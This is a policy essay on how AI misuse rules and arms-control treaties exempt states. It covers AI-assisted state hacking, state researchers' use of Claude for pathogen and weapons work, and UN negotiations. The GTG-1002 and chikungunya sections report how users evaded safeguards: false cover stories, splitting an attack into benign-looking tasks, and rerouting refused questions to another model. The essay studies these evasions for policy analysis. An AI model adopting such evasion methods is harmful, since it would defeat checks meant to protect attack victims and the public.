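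The PLA is exempt from civilian rules that are mostly not about weapons. Sheehan and Singer point out that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. China's most detailed guidance on AI and weapons is in the non-binding framework.

### What China says about military AI

China's main statement on regulating military AI is a position paper it submitted to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. In it, the government asks major countries to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also wants weapons to remain under human control. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 takes a similar position.

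Unlike the framework, these documents cover what states do, and in theory the principles apply to the PLA too. But they set no tests and provide for no inspections, so it would be hard to show that any country had broken them. A government can call its cyber operations prudent and responsible, and few outsiders could prove otherwise. The advice against seeking absolute advantage also suits a country that thinks its main rival is ahead.

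Less is known about what the PLA does with Chinese models. In October 2025, Reuters reported that several PLA procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek models, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used them. A year earlier, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the PLA had adapted Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. These reports are good evidence that the PLA is interested in commercial models, but they don't show how widely its units use them in the field, and they aren't evidence of work on CBRN weapons.

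### Li Qiang on who can use AI responsibly

The Tsinghua collection is the best source on why Chinese scholars concentrate on non-state actors. It appeared in March 2026, after talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and another Western organisation. The centre that published it also does research for Chinese ministries, so its views probably differ little from official ones, although each author writes in their own name.

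One argument for the focus on terrorists and criminals is that they are harder to deter than states. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, writes that non-state actors can hide behind AI's anonymity and need not fear retaliation in kind, so they are willing to try things that states avoid to protect their reputations and interests. This is plausible for biological weapons, where a state that got caught would face very serious consequences. It is much less convincing for cyberattacks, because states can also hide who they are, and many have decided that the risk is worth taking.

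Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, argues that language models can give terrorists some abilities that used to require a state, such as producing propaganda in many languages, while governments have to spend more on defence. He accepts that terrorist groups' use of these models is still scattered and experimental.

Li Qiang, director of the military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law (not the Chinese premier of the same name), makes the broadest claim. He writes that non-state actors can hardly use advanced AI responsibly, and that AI therefore magnifies the threats they already pose.

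In a footnote, Li says he is using the term in its broadest sense, which includes companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as armed groups and loose alliances of hackers. His claim that these actors can hardly use advanced AI responsibly therefore covers Alibaba and Peking University, and it would be easier to accept if he meant only terrorists.

The rest of Li's essay shows that he does not believe this. He describes China's approach as government supervision, corporate responsibility, industry self-regulation and public oversight, and the last three depend heavily on non-state actors. He praises the video app Douyin for attacking its own models to find weaknesses, and Alibaba for managing risks throughout a product's life. He reports that 18 companies have disclosed 43 safety practices under a voluntary commitment. TC260 relies on companies too, and thanks Alibaba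 and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0.

Li could defend the claim by limiting it to terrorists and criminals, but then it would be nearly true by definition, since we call people terrorists because of the harm they intend. He could also say that companies use AI responsibly only when a government supervises them. That view is reasonable and fits the rest of his essay, but it is an argument for supervision, and it applies equally to an army or intelligence service that nobody outside supervises. Li gives no reason to think that states use AI responsibly.

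The definition has another problem in China, where the state owns many of the largest companies and runs nearly all the leading universities. Norinco is a company, so it seems to count as a non-state actor in Li's sense even when it builds vehicles for the army. The UN Security Council's definition in Resolution 1540 avoids this problem by covering only those who are not acting under a state's lawful authority. Li mentions a hard case, the non-state groups that joined cyber operations on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

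His broad definition makes more sense as a description of what the CAC polices. He cites its campaigns against problems with platforms' algorithms and abuses of AI as examples of action against non-state misuse. His list of threats includes separatism, hate speech and privacy violations as well as terrorism. When a Chinese official talks about non-state misuse of AI, an American listener will probably think of a terrorist with a pathogen. If the official uses the term as Li does, it could also mean an app that breaks China's content rules.

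Lu disagrees with Li on this point, at least in emphasis. In his essay for 鲁 and colleagues, he wants governments to stop treating non-state actors only as an outside threat. He wants governments to sort these actors by organisation, technical ability and risk, and let those willing to cooperate help write standards and tests. This seems a better starting point, because it separates the companies that build safeguards from the people they are supposed to stop.

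### Xiao Qian on "safety" and "security"

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, gives a more strategic reason for the focus. She thinks countries broadly agree that cyberattacks and disinformation are near-term dangers, and that CBRN misuse is less likely but would be extremely serious. They disagree about whether to judge risks by the intentions of the people involved or by the effects on the whole system. She connects this with the past year's turn from AI "safety" to AI "security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration gave new duties to CAISI, the American testing centre.

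Xiao worries that this turn makes governments less willing to cooperate, because once they discuss AI mainly as a matter of national security, they tend to treat it as part of their rivalry. She accepts that every country puts its own security first, but wants governments to define the real national security risks narrowly. She considers the misuse of AI by non-state actors a good subject for cooperation because no country can deal with it alone, and working on it could build trust.

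There is fairly little evidence that the name changes caused harm. Xiao says they weakened the momentum of international cooperation, but gives no example of a project that stopped because of them. CAISI still tests models for misuse, and the British institute still publishes its research. An institute focused on security might even be more willing to consider states as attackers, which would fill a gap in many misuse provisions.

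The distinction is also less clear in Chinese, where one word, *anquan* (安全), means both safety and security. Xiao has to write the English terms beside the Chinese ones, and her phrase for "AI security" literally means something like "securitisation", so the translation contains some of her criticism. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, lists national security among the things its framework protects. The framework dealt with both safety and security from the start, so China did not have to turn to security later.

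Xiao's position is close to her government's. In a July 2026 speech, am730 reports, Xi called on countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. Two months later his minister of state security, Chen, described American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure. These positions are compatible if Chen's warning is about one of the real risks that Xiao would keep on the list. But then even a narrow list would include what the American and Chinese governments might do to each other's networks, which is harder to discuss than terrorism because each side would have to talk about its own hackers.

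## State use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons programmes

What states do with AI determines how much it matters that misuse rules leave them out. There is already a good deal of public evidence that states use AI for hacking, though nearly all of it comes from American companies and concerns America's rivals. There is much less evidence on biological and chemical weapons, so people mostly argue about who would gain from a model's help.

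### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, and published its account two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

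Anthropic says Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimated that percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It can only see work done with Claude, so the figure may leave out much of the effort of building the software that ran the attack. Claude's output also sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

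Some security experts doubted the account. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Anthropic did not publish technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, which companies that report an intrusion usually share so that other possible victims can look for them. Anthropic also corrected the first version of its account, in which it had given the rate of requests as thousands per second instead of several per second.

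China's embassy in Washington denied that China was involved. Anthropic didn't publish its reasons for blaming the Chinese state, so outsiders can't judge the attribution. But Anthropic and Google have since described similar operations, which makes it easier to believe the general claim that state-linked hackers can use a model to carry out much of an intrusion.

Anthropic's safeguards applied to the attackers as they would to any users who broke the rules. The company's terms banned malicious hacking, it didn't offer Claude in China, and it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The attackers got around the refusals by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity through its monitoring. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as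 it found them and notifying victims and the authorities.

A criminal gang would have faced the same safeguards, but an American military unit might not have, because the Pentagon has looser terms with Anthropic. The cyber part of California's SB 53 might not cover a campaign like this one, because it applies only to attacks without meaningful human oversight, and people approved the main steps here.

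### State-linked hacking in 2026

The best-documented case since then is Russian. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

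Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. The group stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rewrite the malware until it was no longer detected. Attackers normally have to spend time reworking their malware after each new detection, so the agents saved work for a group that was already skilled.

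A Chinese case is harder to classify, because the operators may have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or neither. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who ran an espionage operation against roughly fifty organisations. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. They collected material that matched the interests of state intelligence, but they concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service.

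Google has published several reports on the same subject, based partly on misuse of its Gemini models. The first of 2026, published in February, found that state-backed groups from China, Iran and North Korea were using Gemini to research victims and prepare attacks, but that AI had not yet produced a "paradigm shift", according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. By September, one China-linked group was using language models to solve problems during an intrusion, and another had tried to use Gemini to build a system to automate the early stages of an intrusion. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* notes that people were still involved and that many of the techniques were being tested.

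In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Google had for the first time identified attackers who used AI to find and exploit software flaws with no human involvement, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. Google did not tie the attackers' system to a government. The operator seemed to be targeting French media, entertainment and education websites, and had left a comment in Russian in a configuration file, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Google also saw evidence that a China-linked group was developing its own automated framework.

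North Korean hackers have used AI tools to carry out attacks and have also tampered with the tools to deliver malware. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that a North Korean group attacking cryptocurrency platforms in the US and Europe altered Claude Code's settings so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, said that attackers were mostly exploiting known flaws, only much faster and on a larger scale. That still helps states a good deal, since many organisations are slow to fix known flaws. Zero-day flaws rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August, according to NTN24. The August figure covers only one month, and NTN24 doesn't specify how many of these flaws involved states or AI.

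All these figures depend on what the companies can detect. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic can detect misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use open-source models or other providers. The published cases may therefore include too many careless attackers and too few of the best state hackers.

### What is known about Western states

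The state-linked hackers in these cases come from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The cases are weak evidence of how Western agencies use AI, because developers look for customers who break their terms. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia, so any use by a Chinese officer breaks its rules. An American officer whose agency has permission could do the same things without appearing in a misuse report, because they wouldn't count as misuse.

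The public evidence about Western agencies mostly concerns access and purchases. It includes the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic and the National Security Agency's access to Mythos. Forbes also reported in November 2025 that US Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that builds AI tools for offensive hacking. None of this proves that a Western agency has used AI to break into a particular network, though it would be surprising if none had tried.

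### Which states the US accuses of having weapons programmes

The U.S. State Department (2025) reports every year on whether countries keep their arms control commitments. In the April 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, it assesses that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The department has said since 2021 that Russia also has an offensive biological weapons programme.

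The department is more cautious about China and Iran. It raises concerns about their research and their compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but does not say that either has an active programme. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the concerns about China include its failure to disclose details of past offensive work on toxins such as ricin and agents such as anthrax and plague.

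In 2022 the State Department found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had not complied with the chemical weapons treaty (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). In 2024 it accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Syria's government fell later that year, and the new government has promised to help destroy the country's remaining chemical weapons.

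Russia, China, Iran and North Korea all deny having biological weapons. Russia, in turn, has claimed since 2022 that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine developed components of such weapons, which Ukraine denies. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* (2026) reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister complained in September 2026 that neither the United States nor Ukraine had answered Russia's questions. Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, had published material in June on about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that studied pathogens. But studying pathogens is normal for a public health laboratory. The UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation that November.

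These are governments' assessments of their rivals, and much of the evidence is secret, so they deserve some caution. Even so, the American findings about Russia and North Korea are more credible than the Russian claims about Ukraine. The Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote* reports that in February 2026 European governments said the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a poison that comes from a South American frog. Russia also denies this. If the European governments are right, a state recently had a rare toxin and was willing to use it, though killing one prisoner takes far less than producing a weapon for an army.

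### Whether AI has helped such a programme

Nobody seems to have published evidence that AI has helped a state build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The closest official claim comes from the US State Department, which said, according to the Washington Times, that China's military continued biological and toxin research with possible military applications in 2024 and was using AI in it. That use of AI could be anything from designing toxins to sorting scientific papers, and such research includes work on vaccines and antidotes.

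Anthropic added five cases from its own platform in September 2026. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

The most worrying case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological classifier, a program that screens requests to its AI model Claude, blocked help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study how it could spread better and evade immunity. The researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. They used a platform that hid its customers' locations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs.

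In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, leaving only the weakest ones, which the company thinks gave mainly clerical help. A third user had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the request. The last two cases involved toxins and state-supported research with largely medical aims.

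There is good evidence that scientists at state institutions want American models for research that a weapons programme could use, but none that these scientists belong to one. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity by what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A scientist's innocent explanation isn't conclusive, though, because most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

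The evidence is stronger for conventional weapons. Anthropic describes six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One actor with links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software that ranks an enemy's air defences in the order to suppress them, then changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests.

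### Do novices or experts gain more?

The usual reason for aiming misuse rules at novices is that states already employ experts, who have less to learn from a model. There are also far more potential extremists than states, and most states have reasons not to release a pathogen that could infect their own people. Safeguards are more likely to work against amateurs, since a rich state can train its own model. A rule strict enough to hinder a weapons scientist would also hinder thousands of vaccine researchers.

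This is a strong reason to start with novices but a weaker reason to cover only them, because it depends on a model being mainly a source of knowledge. A model that can plan experiments, analyse data and write software is more like extra staff, which experts can always use. The weapons engineers in Anthropic's cases already had the hardware and expertise, and they used Claude in place of software engineers.

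Novices also have trouble turning advice into results. In a randomised trial published by the research group Active Site in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with language models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those without, which was not a significant difference. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might do better. Experts don't face this obstacle because they can already do the laboratory work.

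Whether novices or expert teams gain more from an AI model depends partly on whether the gain is measured in relative or absolute terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 0.1% to 1%, and an expert team's from 50% to 60%. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the team's by a fifth, but the model adds about 1 success per 100 attempts by novices and 10 per 100 by expert teams. Novices would still be the larger danger if they made enough attempts, or if states built weapons without using them, so a developer can't determine which group is more dangerous by measuring uplift alone.

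In its assessments, Anthropic has come to take the risk of AI helping experts more seriously. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic did not say that it meant states, but few attackers have more resources. The finding undermines the assumption that people with money and expertise have nothing to gain from AI. However, it is a company's judgement from tests rather than from a real weapons programme, so it doesn't prove that a state would get much closer to a weapon.

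In the same document, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 is about known weapons, and asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use one.
- CB-2 is about novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and has more capable users in mind, such as an expert team with moderate resources.

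The two conclusions are consistent because a model could save a skilled team months of work without being able to help it create something worse than any past pandemic. But the thresholds are a poor fit for a state laboratory that uses AI to improve its work on a known agent. Its staff are far more skilled than the users in CB-1, and its weapon isn't novel enough for CB-2. Safeguards against known weapons should still block many of the laboratory's questions, but they may be less effective against scientists who can break a project into ordinary research questions.

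This happened in the two toxin cases. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer be sure of this for its current models. It has therefore put wider restrictions on recent models, most notably Fable 5, that also cover many legitimate questions.

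Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, like the ones that already exist for cybersecurity. Such a programme would be harder for a state to get around than a classifier, though not impossible. It also covers only the models of the company that runs it. In the chikungunya case, the platform's developer responded to Claude's refusals by sending the sensitive questions to a competitor's model.

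## Treaties and UN resolutions that exempt armed forces

Well before AI models could help anyone build a weapon, governments agreed on rules against terrorism that exempted their own armed forces. These rules appear in treaties on terrorist bombings and nuclear terrorism, and in a Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accepted all three. The main international texts on AI also exempt armed forces, but the great powers now struggle to agree even on texts that leave the military out.

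### The Terrorist Bombings Convention

In June 1996 a truck bomb killed 19 American airmen at Khobar Towers, a housing complex in Saudi Arabia, and the United States soon proposed a treaty on such attacks. The UN General Assembly responded that December by setting up a drafting committee, according to a State Department letter in the records of the US Congress. The Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote a year later, Klein notes in *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings*.

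Parties to the treaty must prosecute or extradite anyone who unlawfully sets off a bomb or "other lethal device" in a public place, government building, transport system or infrastructure, with intent to kill or cause major destruction. Lethal devices include those that spread toxic chemicals, biological agents or radioactive material, so the treaty is an early misuse rule for most CBRN weapons.

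The military exclusion is in Article 19, which the British government reprinted in *The Extradition (Terrorist Bombings) Order 2002* (2002). During an armed conflict, the treaty does not govern actions by armed forces that fall under international humanitarian law (the law of war). It also does not govern what a state's military forces do at any time as part of their official duties, "inasmuch as they are governed by other rules of international law".

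States had a fairly good reason to accept the exclusion. Humanitarian law lets soldiers attack military targets, including government buildings the enemy uses for military purposes. Without the exclusion, a country could have charged a foreign pilot with terrorism for bombing a defence ministry in a war, and every other member would have had to prosecute or extradite him. The exclusion also suited the United States, whose troops had been the victims at Khobar Towers. The treaty protects soldiers in their barracks from terrorists without treating them as possible offenders when they are on duty.

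The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings* (1997) excludes the official activities of a state's military forces only "inasmuch" as other international law governs them. That condition makes the exclusion narrower than the one in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. The convention's preamble adds that leaving an act out "does not condone or make lawful otherwise unlawful acts".

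The treaty is also more exact than the AI Act about who is exempt. It defines military forces as those that a state organises, trains and equips mainly for national defence or security, together with people who support them under their formal command, control and responsibility. A contractor whom the army merely pays would not qualify. An officer of a civilian intelligence agency who planted a bomb in peacetime probably would not either, so other countries could prosecute him. The wartime part is vaguer because it refers to "armed forces" without requiring that they belong to a state, and lawyers disagree about whether it exempts organised rebels.

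Two objections dominated the debate in 1997, according to a UN account on the legal database vLex. Some governments wanted to exempt people fighting foreign occupation, and some thought that certain acts by state forces could also be terrorism. Both objections failed, but the committee still approved the text by consensus. When Pakistan joined in 2002, it declared that the treaty did not apply to armed struggles against foreign occupation, and India and many Western governments objected to that declaration.

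The second objection matters more for misuse rules. By accepting it, a government would have agreed that an act is equally wrong whether a soldier or a terrorist commits it. The negotiators instead left soldiers to a separate body of law, with different tests and weaker enforcement.

### The Nuclear Terrorism Convention

According to *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (2005)*, Russia proposed the treaty on nuclear terrorism. A 1998 United Nations draft already had a paragraph on military forces, copied almost word for word from the preamble of the bombings treaty.

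The negotiations then stalled for years, largely over this exclusion. Some countries without nuclear weapons feared that exempting armed forces from a treaty on nuclear attacks would imply that states could lawfully use nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers would not accept a text implying that such use was unlawful.

Article 4 of the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005) repeats the exclusion for armed forces and the warning that the exclusion does not make unlawful acts lawful. To avoid the question of whether states may lawfully use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, the final text adds that the treaty does not address it in any way. The General Assembly adopted the convention in April 2005, and by July 2025 it had 120 parties, including all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

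This was a reasonable compromise, since a treaty against nuclear terrorism is worth having even without agreement on nuclear deterrence. But the five powers could all join because the treaty did not affect their own arsenals, so their membership is not evidence that they agree about nuclear weapons in general.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's government said he had acted on his own.

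The resolution binds every country because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as a Chatham House briefing explains. It requires states to refrain from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such activity, and to control the materials. The first duty limits what governments themselves may do, but only in their dealings with non-state actors. A government can comply fully while keeping and improving its own nuclear weapons.

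The UN Security Council defines a non-state actor as a person or organization acting without a state's lawful authority in a given activity, whatever a person's job is. If A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology abroad without Pakistan's authority, as Pakistan says, he was a non-state actor in those sales, even though he was a state actor when he used the same technology to enrich uranium for Pakistan's bomb.

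The five permanent members of the Security Council wrote most of Resolution 1540. They argued over an American draft for months before showing it to the ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. China had a reference to intercepting shipments removed. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how a broad American plan against proliferation became a narrower code of conduct that all five could support.

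More than a third of the UN's members attended or spoke at an open debate on Resolution 1540 on 22 April, and Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that the Council did not adopt the text easily. Some governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were making law for every country. Others complained that the five permanent members were demanding new controls from the rest of the world without promising to disarm. The Council still adopted the resolution unanimously. The Disarmament and Security Centre's *Nuclear Terrorism and UN Security Council Resolution 1540* later urged governments to go further and ban the threat or use of nuclear weapons by both states and non-state actors.

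### What the US–Russian initiative achieved

Presidents Bush and Putin announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in St Petersburg in July 2006. Its eight voluntary principles included tracking nuclear material, protecting civilian nuclear facilities, catching smugglers and denying terrorists a safe haven. None of them limited what a nuclear-armed state could do with its own warheads.

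Thirteen countries, including China, attended the first meeting in Morocco that October. The initiative grew to 89 countries, which held more than 100 workshops, exercises and other meetings. They wrote guidance on detecting radioactive material, tracing seized material to its source and responding to an attack.

This probably helped countries whose border police had never practised finding a radioactive source in a lorry. It is much harder to tell whether this prevented an attack. The initiative had no inspectors, and countries judged their own progress.

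After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it ended most of its joint work with the United States on securing Russian nuclear material and boycotted the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, but the two governments continued to co-chair the initiative. Its members held full meetings in Finland, Japan and Argentina between 2015 and 2019. Official work stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and does not appear to have resumed.

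The legal texts lasted better. In November 2022, nine months into the war in Ukraine, the Security Council voted unanimously to extend the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 for ten years. Unlike joint exercises, which someone has to keep organising, a legal duty stays in force when governments stop talking. If two rivals want an agreement on terrorists' use of AI to outlast a crisis, they should put at least part of it into law.

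In March 2022 invading Russian troops attacked and occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and Ukraine's president accused Russia of nuclear terror. A terrorist group that deliberately damaged a reactor to cause a radiation leak would be committing an offence under the nuclear terrorism treaty that Russia had proposed, but Article 4 of that treaty exempts soldiers in a war. Humanitarian law has its own rules on attacking nuclear power plants, but sixteen years of cooperation on nuclear terrorism had not strengthened them.

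### AI agreements for civilian uses

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Biden administration signed it, but China did not. Article 3 treats two kinds of government work differently:

- On national security, a country does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.
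- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.

A government could therefore choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence service, but it could not apply it to its army, because the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work. Civil society groups objected mainly to the national security clause. Neither clause matters much for weapons, since the treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law and has no specific rules on CBRN misuse.

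The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265. China News Service reported that the Assembly adopted it by consensus in March 2024, so China and Russia both accepted it. The resolution covers only AI "in the non-military domain". It warns about the malicious use of AI, but mostly as an obstacle to sustainable development. The limit probably made consensus easier because it kept the long dispute over autonomous weapons out of the negotiations.

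In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel can still study whether a model helps people design a pathogen, and its findings would apply to state laboratories as well as terrorists. But it has no mandate to examine how armies use such a model.

Exempting armed forces no longer guarantees agreement between the great powers. In February 2026 the United States voted against the list of experts for the panel. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, the American representative rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council that September, while the Chinese representative called for limits and close cooperation.

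Two months later a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft that supported the panel and the dialogue. The draft excluded military uses, according to Kommersant, but still passed by only 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the European Union, while the Russian news site Nakanune lists China among those in favour. Russia's deputy representative said that Western countries particularly disliked the draft's passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies.

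### The separate talks on military AI

Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings. Since 2023, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which end in voluntary statements. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsor a yearly General Assembly resolution on the subject. The table gives the American and Chinese positions on these and two related resolutions.

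| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Resolution on military AI, 2024 | For | For |
| Resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | For |
| Resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Did not vote against |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
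| REAIM statement, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

In the 2024 committee vote, only North Korea and Russia opposed the resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in opposition. The resolution asked for little more than three days of informal talks. American diplomats still warned that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

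China's record looks better, but China has also been careful. It voted for a resolution that commits states to talks, but declined to endorse the more detailed Seoul blueprint and abstained from a vote on autonomous weapons. A government can support such talks for years without accepting any limit on its own military AI.

A UN General Assembly resolution demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists nine opponents, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia. The American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they seem to have objected less to human control than to other countries making demands about their arsenals.

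States and non-governmental organisations still met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls this the first such meeting under UN auspices. In October, 171 countries supported the third resolution on military AI, which adds a "structured dialogue" (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The South Korean government's announcement did not name the resolution's opponents.

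*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, finds that these efforts grew in breadth and depth during 2025. The number of meetings did grow, but the REAIM summits lost support. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul blueprint, while only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the statement there. Separate negotiations on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 around 100 countries wanted regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, and the conference agreed only to further talks over the next two years.

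### Weapons research and cyberattacks

Nearly all of this work is about human control over the use of force. The resolution on autonomous weapons concerns machines that select and attack targets, and the one on nuclear command concerns the decision to launch. Neither would apply to a state laboratory that asked a model how to make a toxin more stable. The 2024 resolution on military AI does mention the spread of dangerous capabilities as a risk, but only their "proliferation to non-State actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

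The main exception is the Seoul blueprint, which the United States endorsed. It calls for preventing AI from contributing to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction by "state and non-state actors", including terrorist groups. It comes closest of the AI texts here to opposing weapons misuse regardless of who commits it.

The blueprint is only weak evidence of a shared concern. It is voluntary, China did not endorse it, and the Trump administration did not endorse its successor. And "proliferation" usually means the spread of weapons to those who lack them, so a nuclear power could use AI to design a better warhead without clearly going against the text.

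A separate UN forum covers cyberattacks as part of information technology generally. Its working group agreed in 2025 to set up a permanent mechanism, according to Reaching Critical Will. The forum's most useful rule dates from 2015, when experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that break international law. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

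That norm applies to a government's own hackers, whether or not they use AI. An army that used a model to shut down hospitals in peacetime would violate it. But the norm is voluntary, and it does not cover espionage, so it would probably not apply to a campaign like GTG-1002.

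## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Diplomats and security officials from the United States and China began direct talks on AI under President Biden. In 2026, the two governments' chief trade negotiators took over most of these talks. Each government publishes its own account of them, and the accounts often differ on what the danger is.

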